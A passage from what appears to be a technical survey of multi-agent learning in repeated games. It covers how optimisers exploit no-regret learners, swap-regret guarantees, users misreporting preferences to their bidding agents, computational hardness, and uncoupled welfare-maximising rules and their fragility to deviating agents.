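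The follower gives up only 0.05 each time the leader tries a₁, and a leader with a good bandit algorithm soon rarely tries it. The total reward rises from 0.4 to 1.2, but the leader's payoff falls by a third, below its γ-tolerant target, which is 0.25 in this game for any γ of 0.05 or more. Donahue and colleagues' guarantees don't cover this case because the guarantees require the follower's replies to become nearly optimal for every action the leader keeps playing.

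Yu and Chen also give a procedure for finding the follower's best manipulation. The follower starts with the cell it likes most and plans to answer every other leader action with the reply that is worst for the leader. If the leader would still prefer the chosen cell, the plan works. Otherwise, the follower tries its next favourite. The leader always ends up with at least its maximin value, because it could otherwise do better with another action. In the example, 0.2 is exactly that value.

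The same procedure changes the outcome of Game 1, where the equilibrium gives the leader 0.6 and the follower almost nothing. If the follower answers a₁ with b₂, it loses only δ each time, and the leader learns to play a₂. The leader then gets 0.5 and the follower gets 0.6. A selfish follower can therefore raise the pair's total reward by deliberately giving bad replies.

The follower needs to know the leader's rewards to do this. If the leader got 0.5 from (a₁, b₂) instead of 0.1, the follower's own rewards would not change, but answering a₁ with b₂ would keep the leader at a₁ and leave the follower with 0.05. Yu and Chen conclude that a follower that sees only its own rewards should simply learn its best replies. Their argument is informal, though. The follower also sees the leader's actions, so it could try one set of replies for a long time and see how the leader responds.

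If the follower gets noisy observations of both players' rewards, it can learn the manipulation during play. Yu and Chen prove that their algorithm for this case converges to the best manipulation when paired with suitable leader algorithms. In their simulated five-action game, manipulation raised the follower's average reward by about 0.22 when it knew all the rewards and by about 0.3 when it had to learn them. Yu and Chen don't report how the manipulation affected the leader's reward.

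*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) examines a similar trade-off between an agent and a regulator. The regulator offers incentives for choosing a sustainable option and estimates the agent's type from its choices. By imitating another type, the agent loses something on each incentive offered, but it can also change which incentives the regulator offers later. The agent gains only if the better incentives are worth more than what it loses by choosing as the other type would.

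In Yu and Chen's example, the leader could resist by not learning. If it always plays a₁, the follower does best to answer with b₁, and the payoffs return to 0.3 and 0.1. But if the leader always plays a₁ and the follower always plays b₂, they get 0.1 and 0.05, each agent's lowest payoff in the table. Two arrangements are therefore stable. Either the leader always plays a₁ and the follower learns, or the leader learns and the follower steers it. Each agent gets a higher payoff in the arrangement where the other one adapts.

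### What an optimiser can extract from a no-regret learner

An agent that plans ahead can also exploit a learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies two agents that choose their actions simultaneously in each of T rounds. One is a no-regret learner, which means its external regret grows sublinearly in T. The other, the optimiser, knows the game and plans its actions over all T rounds. The optimiser's Stackelberg value is the payoff it would get in equilibrium if it moved first and could commit to a random mixture of actions.

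Deng and colleagues show that the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated by the others. The optimiser only has to keep playing a mixture that makes the desired reply clearly better for the learner than the rest. In the small example game from the opening section, a leader that plays a₁ 40% of the time makes b₁ better than b₂ by 0.01 for the follower. If the follower's regret after a million rounds is 1,000, it has played b₂ in at most 100,000 of them.

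The optimiser can sometimes earn much more by changing its behaviour partway through. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, in which 0.02 stands for a small positive number. Each cell lists the optimiser's payoff first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser plays Top** | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Optimiser plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

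The optimiser would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimiser loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0 whatever the learner plays, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

Now suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The optimiser proceeds in two stages:

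1. It plays Top for 5,000 rounds. The learner plays Left and builds up a total of 100 for that action. Right would have earned 0, and Mid would have lost 5,000.
2. It plays Bottom for the other 5,000 rounds. Left loses its lead after 100 rounds, so the learner switches to Right. Mid now gains 1 per round, but it doesn't make up its earlier losses until the end.

The optimiser earns 2 in each of the last 4,900 rounds, which averages 0.98 per round over the whole game. The learner gains 100 from Left, loses it and then earns nothing, so it finishes with about 0. It would also have got 0 at the Stackelberg equilibrium, so this exploitation benefits the optimiser without making the learner worse off. But the learner could have earned 1 per round for nearly half the game by playing Mid.

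The same plan works against any mean-based algorithm, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is far below that of the best action. Multiplicative weights and standard versions of EXP3 are mean-based. The learner's external regret stays low because no single action would have done better over the whole game. Its swap regret is 0.49 per round because replacing Right with Mid would have gained 1 in each of the 4,900 rounds.

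Low swap regret prevents this kind of exploitation. If a learner has low swap regret, each action it plays must be close to the best reply to the optimiser's average mixture over the rounds in which the learner played that action. In those rounds, the optimiser therefore earns about what it would have earned by committing to that mixture, which can't be more than its Stackelberg value. The same limit holds for any no-regret learner in a constant-sum game, or in a game where the learner has only two actions.

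*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows the converse. If a learner's algorithm doesn't guarantee low swap regret, there is a game in which an optimiser earns more than its Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to T. As Hartline points out, even as the learner's swap regret shrinks, the optimiser's payoff may fall to its Stackelberg value very slowly, and games with private information or several stages need stronger guarantees.

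Low swap regret wouldn't have helped the leader in Yu and Chen's example, because the follower uses the same rule throughout and a₂ is the leader's best action against that rule. Low swap regret stops an opponent from profiting by changing its behaviour over time, but the opponent can still choose a fixed rule that favours it.

The optimiser's advantage is also less certain when it faces more than one learner. The 2022 paper *Playing against no-regret players* gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the optimiser earns strictly less than its Stackelberg value. The paper instead proves a guarantee based on what the optimiser could get if the learners coordinated their replies.

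### Whether two careful learners would stay that way

If both agents have low swap regret, neither can exploit the other by changing its behaviour over time. Either might still gain by committing to a fixed mixture of actions. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows when this gives an agent a reason to switch algorithms.

The small example game shows the problem. Suppose its two agents choose simultaneously, so that neither leads. The row agent, which chooses between a₁ and a₂, does best with a₁ against b₁ and a₂ against b₂. The column agent does best with b₂ against a₁ and b₁ against a₂. For every pair of actions, one agent would do better by switching, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium. The first row of the table gives their long-run averages when both have low swap regret.

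| How the agents play | Row agent | Column agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both learn | 0.467 | 0.125 |
| Row plays a₁ 40% of the time, column learns | 0.540 | 0.140 |
| Column plays b₁ 60% of the time, row learns | 0.460 | 0.180 |
| Both keep to these fixed mixtures | 0.452 | 0.136 |

If the row agent commits, both agents gain, because playing a₁ a steady 40% of the time makes b₁ a more rewarding reply. If the column agent commits instead, it gains 0.055 and the row agent loses only 0.007. But if both commit, each does worse than it would by learning while the other commits.

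When both agents have low swap regret, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which neither agent could gain by always replacing one of its actions with another. Brown and colleagues show that some pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is stable if and only if the game has a correlated equilibrium that gives each agent its own Stackelberg value. Every such pair is stable only if all the game's correlated equilibria give each agent that value. A computer can check both conditions efficiently.

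Brown and colleagues prove that almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium has no stable pair of no-swap-regret learners. A stable pair would need a correlated equilibrium that gives both agents their Stackelberg values. In almost all games, each agent has only one Stackelberg equilibrium, so the two agents' Stackelberg equilibria would have to be the same outcome. The agent that replies in a Stackelberg equilibrium plays a single action, and each agent is the one replying in the other's equilibrium. Both agents would therefore play single actions, and the outcome would be a pure Nash equilibrium. Zero-sum games are an important exception because committing to a mixture gives neither agent an advantage, even when there is no pure Nash equilibrium.

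An agent can sometimes gain just by accepting a weaker guarantee for itself. Brown and colleagues give this example, with agent A's payoff listed first:

| | B plays b₁ | B plays b₂ | B plays b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a₁** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **A plays a₂** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A plays a₃** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both agents have low swap regret, A's long-run average payoff is always 0. For example, they may settle on (a₁, b₁), where B gets 2. If A switches to an algorithm that guarantees only low external regret, its long-run average payoff is at least 0 and can reach 1.

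A averages 1 when the agents divide the rounds equally between two patterns. In one half, B plays b₂ while A plays a₂ two-thirds of the time and a₃ otherwise. In the other half, B plays b₃ while A plays a₁ two-thirds of the time and a₃ otherwise. B has no swap regret, and no single action would have earned A more than 1. But A would gain 1/3 per round by replacing a₂ with a₃, so a no-swap-regret algorithm would not keep playing this way. B averages 4/3, less than the 2 it gets at (a₁, b₁).

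Reaching this outcome takes coordination. Brown and colleagues prove that suitable algorithms exist by having both agents follow a shared schedule. Each agent returns to ordinary learning if the other departs from the schedule too often. Two independently designed learners would have no such schedule, and A might still earn 0. A could do better by giving up its regret guarantee. If A commits to playing a₁ just under two-thirds of the time and a₃ otherwise, B's best reply is b₃, and A earns almost 5/3 while B earns slightly more than 4/3.

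### Choosing an algorithm for an unknown opponent

An agent often has to choose its algorithm before it knows what the other agent wants. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, ask which algorithms make sense in this case. The learner knows its own payoffs and commits to an algorithm. An optimiser, whose payoffs the learner doesn't know, then plans its best response over the whole interaction.

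One algorithm dominates another if the learner does at least as well with it against every optimiser and substantially better against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it. This definition compares only the learner's payoffs across different optimisers, so the outcome need not be Pareto-efficient for the two agents, and the optimiser may do badly.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe each algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run patterns of joint play that an optimiser can bring about against it. A learner that chooses an algorithm therefore chooses a menu, and the optimiser picks the pattern on it that gives the optimiser the highest payoff. In Deng and colleagues' game, the menu of a mean-based learner includes the pattern of Top against Left for half the rounds and Bottom against Right for the rest. The menu of a no-swap-regret learner excludes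 this pattern, because Right is a bad reply to Bottom.

All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu. It consists of every pattern of play in which the learner best responds to some mixed strategy of the opponent, and all averages of such patterns. The menu of any other no-regret algorithm contains all of these and may contain more. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that no-swap-regret algorithms are Pareto-optimal, whereas in some games other algorithms dominate multiplicative weights and a broad family of related methods.

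But low swap regret isn't the only reasonable choice. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that infinitely many other menus are Pareto-optimal. A no-regret menu with flat sides is Pareto-optimal exactly when the patterns that are worst for the learner are the same as in the no-swap-regret menu. A learner can therefore start from the no-swap-regret menu and add patterns it expects to be useful, as long as this doesn't change which patterns are worst for it. The added patterns help the learner against optimisers that choose one it also likes, but hurt it against others.

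Earlier work that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite shows that using a manipulable algorithm can hurt or help a learner, depending on the opponent. In repeated auctions, a seller can take the full value of the trade from a mean-based bidder. In some contract problems, however, both agents earn more if the learner uses an algorithm that the optimiser can manipulate, so a learner that ruled out all manipulation would lose this benefit.

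These results describe the limit of very long interactions in which each agent sees the other's mixed strategy in every round. Some of them also hold for learners that don't know their own payoffs in advance, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues say that domination between algorithms is less well understood for such learners. These include the bandit learners in Donahue and colleagues' model.

### Misreporting goals to one's own agent

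A person who can't change an agent's algorithm can sometimes still change the goals it pursues. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who enter their preferences into software that then plays a game for them. For example, an advertiser might tell a bidding program how much a click is worth. The programs use no-regret algorithms, and each user cares about their average result, judged by their true preferences.

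The program tries to maximise whatever goal the user reports, and the other program adapts to its behaviour. A false report can therefore work like a commitment, so reporting the truth may not be the user's best choice.

Kolumbus and Nisan illustrate this with two firms that sell the same product. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce, and each firm's true cost is 0.5 per unit. If a firm reports a lower cost to its own program, the program produces more, and the rival's program produces less in response. The table gives the results, with profits calculated from the true costs.

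| Reported costs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Firm 1 reports 0.375, firm 2 reports 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Both report 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If only firm 1 misreports its cost, it gains and firm 2 loses more than 40% of its profit. But firm 2 also has an incentive to misreport. In equilibrium, both firms report a cost of 0.4, and each earns less than if both told the truth. Their customers benefit from the lower price. In other markets of this kind, a firm with lower costs than its rival can drive the rival out by understating those costs further, which raises its own profit.

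Both users can also do better by misreporting than by telling the truth. In another example, the first user has an action that is better for them whatever the second user does. If both tell the truth, the first user's program learns to play this action and earns 2. The first user can instead exaggerate the value of one outcome of the other action, so that the program sometimes plays that action. The second user's program then changes its behaviour, and the first user's payoff can approach 3.5. Once the second user also misreports, the payoffs approach 3 and 4. This game has a pure Nash equilibrium, so having one isn't enough to make honest learning stable.

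In a third class of games, the agents' interests conflict, as in matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, truthful reports give the users 1/5 and 1/3. If only the first user misreports, that user can get 1/3, and the other still gets 1/3. But when both choose their reports strategically, the equilibrium payoffs are again 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that equilibrium payoffs equal the truthful ones in every two-action game of this class.

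An auction rule that rewards honest bidding may no longer reward honesty when people bid through learning agents. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding their true value. Kolumbus and Nisan report from a companion paper that users of no-regret bidding agents have a reason to misstate their values to their agents in such an auction. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid below their true value, users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

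### Whether computational hardness protects learners

An optimiser might fail to exploit a learner because the best plan is too hard to compute. Deng and colleagues describe the learner's state by the total payoff each of its actions would have earned so far. The optimiser must move this state through a sequence of useful positions. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best sequence.

In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always bring the optimiser within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence of unmixed actions. This is true even though the optimiser knows both agents' payoffs and the learner's exact algorithm. The result covers every deterministic mean-based learner whose threshold for abandoning bad actions shrinks quickly enough, and it holds even if the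 optimiser may use random mixtures of actions.

Their paper extends two recent results. In 2024, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis showed that it is hard to plan against fictitious play, a simple algorithm that replies to the opponent's past average. In 2025, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved that no efficient method for playing against multiplicative weights can always get within a fixed loss per round of the best plan, and asked whether the same was true for other learners.

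The proof by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis takes a hard problem about networks, finding a large set of points with no two directly connected, and turns it into a game. For each point, the optimiser has one action that builds up the past payoff of a particular reply, and another that earns a reward while the learner plays that reply. If the optimiser builds up two connected points, the learner prefers a different reply that gives the optimiser no reward. A plan with a high reward therefore reveals a large set of unconnected points.

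In the proof's plan for earning that reward, the learner gains while the optimiser builds up a reply, then loses about the same amount while the optimiser collects the reward. The learner ends up with roughly 0, which a neutral action could also have earned it. The optimiser's reward doesn't come out of the learner's total, much as in Deng and colleagues' three-action game.

This hardness gives any particular learner little protection. The games in the proof grow with the size of the network, and a network with 50 points gives the optimiser 101 actions. Despite the theorem, an optimiser that knows a profitable plan for a small game can still use it. In Deng and colleagues' game, the optimiser only has to switch actions once, and a user who misreports a cost only has to change one number. Yu and Chen's follower can find its best manipulation by checking each cell of the reward table, which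 takes at most 25 checks when each agent has five actions.

The theorem also doesn't rule out plans that are profitable but not close to the best. The loss per round that it rules out is at most about 0.02, on a scale where the optimiser's payoffs run from 0 to 1. This isn't negligible in the games used for the proof, where even the best plan may earn only four times that loss. But an optimiser can do better than its Stackelberg value without coming close to the best plan. For example, researchers who train agents to influence each other's learning look for profitable behaviour by trial and error.

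In zero-sum games, an optimiser gains little by planning ahead. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that simply playing the best reply to the learner's current mixed strategy earns almost as much as the best possible plan. The difference is at most the learner's regret. If that regret is 1,000 after a million rounds, no plan can earn the optimiser more than 0.001 per round above what it could guarantee itself against any opponent, and the learner loses whatever the optimiser gains.

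Not knowing the game can be a greater obstacle than computing a plan. Brown and colleagues construct games in which an optimiser that doesn't know the learner's payoffs needs exponentially many rounds to discover its Stackelberg strategy against one mean-based learner. The learner has safe replies that do fairly well against two different optimiser actions, so to see the learner's best reply to a new action, the optimiser has to play that action more than twice as often as any it has tried before. Testing 20 actions in turn would take more than a million rounds.

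In the same games, an optimiser facing a no-swap-regret learner can find its Stackelberg strategy in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions. A guarantee that limits how much an optimiser can extract can therefore also help the optimiser reach that limit sooner. Whether this is bad for the learner depends on the game. In the small example game, the column agent gets a higher payoff when the row agent finds and plays a good fixed mixture than when both keep learning, so delaying the row agent would lower both agents' payoffs.

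## Learning rules that aim for the highest joint welfare

Two learners can do badly together even if neither tries to exploit the other. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists agent 1's utility, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
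|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Welfare is 1.0 if both agents cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.4 if both defect. But an agent earns at least 0.2 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does.

### Low regret and low utility

An agent's external regret in this game grows by at least 0.2 each time it cooperates. If its regret after a million rounds is 1,000, it has cooperated in at most 5,000 of them. Any two no-regret learners therefore end up defecting almost all the time and earn about 0.2 each per round. Two agents that always cooperated would each earn 0.5 per round but have an external regret of 0.3 per round.

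The equilibrium targets from earlier sections don't help either. Even when one agent moves first, the Stackelberg equilibrium is mutual defection, so a pair that always defects has no regret against it.

Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, simulated a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each agent 0.9 and mutual defection pays each 0.1. A lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets 0. They paired multiplicative weights with a no-swap-regret algorithm, and each algorithm with a copy of itself, in 100 runs of 1,000 turns. In every pairing, the agents were mostly defecting within the first 100 turns, and each averaged 0.11 per turn.

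The speed follows from the algorithm. At the learning rate Xu and colleagues chose, multiplicative weights halves an action's weight for each unit of loss. Defecting loses 0.1 less per turn than cooperating, so after 100 turns its weight is about 1,000 times the weight of cooperating.

Two agents that picked actions at random averaged 0.50 each, more than four times as much as the learners. But a random agent paired with a learner got only 0.06, while the learner got 0.55.

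### A rule based on moods

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, designed a rule that leads agents to the highest welfare even when that outcome isn't an equilibrium. The rule is completely uncoupled, meaning each agent uses only its own past actions and utilities. They had wind farms in mind, where each turbine affects the wind that reaches others, but engineers understand these effects poorly and the turbines can't observe one another's settings.

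Each agent keeps a baseline action, a baseline utility and a "mood", which is a label for one of two modes of behaviour. The rule also has a small positive parameter, written here as η. With two agents, each round works as follows:

1. A content agent repeats its baseline action, except that with probability η² it experiments with another one. A discontent agent picks an action at random.
2. If a content agent repeats its baseline action and gets its baseline utility, nothing changes.
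3. Otherwise, the agent's latest action and utility u become its new baseline. It is then content with probability η^(1−u) and discontent if not.

With more agents, the exponent in step 1 must be at least the number of agents.

When η is 0.01, a content agent experiments once in 10,000 rounds. An agent accepts a new utility of 0.8 about 40% of the time, one of 0.5 about 10% of the time, and one of 0 1% of the time.

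Suppose both agents are content with cooperating, and agent 1 experiments with defection. Agent 1 gets a utility of 0.8 and may well accept this. But agent 2's utility falls from 0.5 to 0, so agent 2 almost certainly becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. Once agent 2 defects too, agent 1's utility falls to 0.2, and agent 1 probably becomes discontent as well. Both then choose at random until they accept the same outcome. Defection therefore rarely lasts, although neither agent knows what the other did.

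### Why the agents favour the highest total

The agents accept or reject an outcome independently, so the chance that both accept it in the same round is the product of two probabilities:

η^(1−u₁) × η^(1−u₂) = η^(2−W), where W is the welfare of the outcome.

Multiplying the agents' acceptance probabilities adds their utilities in the exponent, although no agent calculates the sum. With η = 0.01, the chance that both agents accept is 1% for mutual cooperation, 0.4% for each outcome with one defector and 0.06% for mutual defection. Once the agents have settled on an outcome, only an experiment can disturb it, and experiments are equally likely at every outcome. The agents therefore spend the most time at the outcome they are most likely to accept.

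This advantage grows as η shrinks. A state is *stochastically stable* if the long-run share of time spent in it stays above zero as η approaches zero. Marden and colleagues prove that the stable states are exactly those in which every agent is content and has a baseline that matches what it currently gets, and the actions maximise welfare.

Their proof compares powers of η. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, leaving any settled outcome takes one experiment, which costs a factor of η². Moving from general discontent to a given outcome costs η^(2−W). To compare outcomes, the proof adds up the exponents on the easiest routes that lead to each one from everywhere else. The four settled outcomes have the following totals:

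- Mutual cooperation: 3 × 2 + 1.0 = 7.0
- One defector: 3 × 2 + 1.2 = 7.2
- Mutual defection: 3 × 2 + 1.6 = 7.6

When all agents are discontent, the total is 4 × 2 = 8. As η approaches zero, only the state with the lowest total is stable, and that state is mutual cooperation.

The theorem applies to interdependent games, in which any group that leaves out at least one agent can always change its actions in a way that alters the utility of someone outside it. With two agents, each can always affect the other. Marden and colleagues give an example where only one agent has this power. The row agent gets 0.5 from action A and 0.25 from action B, whatever the column agent does. The column agent gets 0.75 if both play B, but at most 0.25 if the row agent plays A. Welfare is highest when both play B, but the outcome where both play A, which gives the column agent 0.25, is stochastically stable because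 the column agent's discontent can't affect the row agent.

### How long it takes

The theorem describes behavior in the limit and gives no bound on how long the agents take to find the best outcome. A rough calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that this limitation is severe even with two agents and two actions.

| η | Average time before an experiment disturbs a settled outcome | Share of time at mutual cooperation |
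|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,000 rounds | A little over half |
| 0.0001 | 50 million rounds | About three-quarters |
| 3 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10²² rounds | About 99% |

A small η makes the agents choose well in the long run, but it also makes them keep a bad early choice for a very long time. Mutual cooperation yields only 0.2 more welfare than the next-best outcome here, and a larger η would work if this gap were wider.

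More agents make the problem worse. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback*, ran the rule for 10 billion steps in one game with ten agents and two actions each. Even with the best η they tried, the agents spent a negligible share of the time at the best outcome, and average welfare was about 11% below the maximum. With ten agents, each agent's chance of experimenting at a given step is at most η¹⁰. If η is 0.1, each agent experiments about once in the whole run. The test covered only one game, and the rule was a rival to the paper's own algorithm, but the result fits the calculation above.

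### Noise and trial-and-error learning

Noise is also a problem, because a content agent reacts to any change in its utility. In Donahue and colleagues' model, rewards vary randomly from round to round, so an agent would almost never receive its baseline utility again. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends the welfare result to games with independent random disturbances drawn from a finite set.

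Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, handle noise more directly. Their agents repeat an action for many rounds, average the utility and round the average to a coarse scale before they react. With noise as large as in Donahue and colleagues' model, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 400 rounds, which would make every step of learning 400 times as long.

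Taupin and colleagues build on *trial-and-error learning*, a related family of rules with two extra moods, hopeful and watchful. An agent in either mood waits another round before deciding how to react. Where equilibria exist, trial-and-error learning favours those with the highest welfare. Favouring equilibria gives each agent less reason to change its action, but the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. If some outcome gives every agent a utility of 1, the improved version by Taupin and colleagues is certain to reach such an outcome eventually and stay there. They also show that slowly reducing the rate of experimentation gives a stronger form of convergence than keeping it fixed.

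### One agent that departs from the rule

Shah and Marden study what happens when every agent but one follows Marden and colleagues' rule. The table shows what their results imply for the Prisoner's Dilemma when agent 2 follows the rule. The figures are long-run utilities as η approaches zero.

| What agent 1 does | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 0.8 |
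| Always defects | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chooses at random | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Doubles the weight on its own utility | 0.8 | 0 |
| Uses an algorithm built to exploit the rule | 0.8 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates can't react when the other agent defects. Agent 2 then gets 0.5 for cooperating and 0.8 for defecting, so it settles on defecting. The game itself is interdependent, but cooperation is no longer protected because the first agent's action is fixed.

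An agent that chooses at random keeps changing the other's utility, so the other agent stays discontent and chooses at random too. All four outcomes then occur equally often. Each agent averages 0.375, less than under cooperation but more than the 0.2 that two no-regret learners get.

Agent 1 can also keep the rule and change one parameter. Shah and Marden let each agent accept a utility of u with probability η^(k(1−u)), where k is between 0 and 1. A higher k makes the agent harder to satisfy. If both agents have the same k, they still maximise the sum of their utilities. If agent 1 uses k = 1 and agent 2 uses k = ½, the stable outcome maximises agent 2's utility plus twice agent 1's. This weighted sum is 1.5 for mutual cooperation and 1.6 when only agent 1 defects, so agent 1 gets 0.8 and agent 2 gets nothing. In this game, agent 1 gains from the change whenever its weight relative to agent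 2's exceeds 5/3. It cannot gain this way if agent 2 already uses the maximum, k = 1.

The exploiting algorithm doesn't have this limit. Agent 1 never experiments while content, but it can spontaneously become discontent, and is much more likely to when its utility is low. In Shah and Marden's example with η = 0.01, it would stay content for about three rounds at a utility of 0.5 and about 840 rounds at 0.8. As η approaches zero, the only stable outcome is for agent 1 to defect and agent 2 to cooperate. Shah and Marden prove that such an algorithm secures the deviating agent's highest utility in every interdependent game. But to tune it, the agent needs to know that highest utility and the smallest difference between any two of its utility levels, which a learner would not know at the start.

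### Why no uncoupled rule avoids this

Shah and Marden prove that for any completely uncoupled rule that leads to maximum welfare in every finite interdependent game, there is some game in which an agent gains by switching to another completely uncoupled rule.

The argument needs only the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both agents have such a rule, but agent 1 distorts its utilities before feeding them to its own copy. It enters 0 as 0, 0.2 as 0.01, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.8 as 0.9. Agent 2 sees only its own utilities, so the pair behaves exactly as two honest agents would in a game where agent 1 really had the distorted values. In that game, the totals are as follows:

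| Outcome | Agent 1's distorted utility | Agent 2's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Only agent 1 defects | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Only agent 2 defects | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Both defect | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

The rule has to find the highest total, so it leads the pair to the outcome where only agent 1 defects. Agent 1's true utility there is 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it had been honest. The distortion keeps agent 1's utilities in the same order without making any two equal, so the distorted game is still interdependent and the rule's guarantee still applies. The distortion works like the false reports that users give their programs in Kolumbus and Nisan's work.

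If both agents used this distortion with Marden and colleagues' rule, each outcome with one defector would have a distorted total of 0.9, while mutual cooperation would have only 0.04. The agents would take turns exploiting each other over long periods and average 0.4 each, which is less than they would get from honest cooperation but twice what they would get from mutual defection.

The theorem allows for games in which no agent gains by deviating. If the agents have identical utilities, for example, the outcome with the highest welfare is already each agent's best. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent with no knowledge of the game could find a distortion that benefits it. A rule might also avoid the theorem by working only in some games or by accepting less than the maximum welfare. In *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*,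 Crandall and Goodrich study an algorithm that settles for good-enough payoffs. They report that it learns to cooperate with a copy of itself in a social dilemma without letting selfish agents exploit it.

Shah and Marden also prove that no completely uncoupled rule can handle a random or stubborn partner in every interdependent game. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a counterexample for the random partner, because a partner that defects half the time makes steady mutual cooperation impossible.

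The general proof uses three agents for the case where a partner always plays its part of a welfare-maximising outcome, but two are enough. Suppose agent 1 always cooperates, either in the Prisoner's Dilemma or in a second game that differs only in giving agent 1 0.6 instead of 0 when only agent 2 defects. In the second game, welfare is highest, at 1.4, when only agent 2 defects. Agent 2 should therefore defect in that game and cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can't tell which one it is playing because it gets 0.5 from cooperating and 0.8 from defecting in both.

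Another of their results does depend on a third agent. When one agent is stubborn, the others may fail to maximise even their own combined welfare. In the three-agent example, one of the remaining agents gains 0.1 from an action that lowers the other's payoff by 0.8, and the harmed agent cannot influence that choice. With only two agents, one of them stubborn, the single remaining learner only has to find its own best reply.

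### What one-bit signals add

Shah and Marden suggest that communication or coordination may make such rules more robust. Some earlier work adds a little communication, mainly to relax the conditions on the game. In *A Distributed Learning Algorithm with Bit-valued Communications for Multi-agent Welfare Optimization*, agents follow a version of Marden and colleagues' rule and also exchange single bits. According to Kiremitci and colleagues, the bits carry the agents' moods, and the game doesn't have to be interdependent if influence and messages together connect the agents.

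Kiremitci and colleagues use one bit per agent per round in a simpler way. The agents first explore by choosing actions at random. After each round, an agent with utility u broadcasts a 1 with probability η^(1−u) and a 0 otherwise. When everyone broadcasts a 1, each agent adds a point to the action it just played. When exploration ends, each agent commits to its action with the most points.

With two agents, the chance that both send a 1 is again η^(2−W), so outcomes with higher welfare collect more points. In 10,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with η = 0.01, each agent expects about 35 points for cooperating and 12 for defecting, so both would usually commit to cooperation. In that time, Marden and colleagues' agents would on average have gone through only two settled periods.

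The formal guarantee requires many more rounds. Kiremitci and colleagues prove that regret against the maximum welfare grows only as log T, but the constant can be enormous. For this game and a trillion rounds, their formula gives an exploration phase of about 170 billion rounds, even with the best choice of η. The theorem also assumes that rewards have no noise and that only one outcome has the highest welfare. If several outcomes tie, the agents may choose actions that don't match.

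Kiremitci and colleagues don't analyse false signals, but we can use their formula to work out how much damage such signals can do. Suppose agent 2 broadcasts a 1 every time it gets 0.8, and never otherwise. In 10,000 rounds, the outcome where only agent 2 defects occurs about 2,500 times, and agent 1 honestly sends a 1 in about 25 of these. All the points come from that outcome, so agent 1 commits to cooperating and gets nothing from then on, while agent 2 defects and gets 0.8.

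A faulty signal also causes harm. If agent 2's bit were stuck at 1, the points would reflect only agent 1's utility, so the pair would commit to agent 1's favourite outcome. If the bit were stuck at 0, neither agent would collect any points, so both would have to choose blindly.

Agent 2 can exploit agent 1 even without lying. It can signal honestly until both have committed to cooperation and then defect for the remaining rounds, because agent 1 has stopped learning. One bit about how satisfied an agent is doesn't let the other check what it earned or did. *Distributed Learning Algorithm for Multi agent Welfare Optimization* (Menon and Baras, 2016) rules out such behaviour by explicitly assuming that agents are "non-strategic". Marden and colleagues note that agents that can observe each other's actions can make their own cooperation depend on what the others do.

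### When the highest total leaves one agent with little

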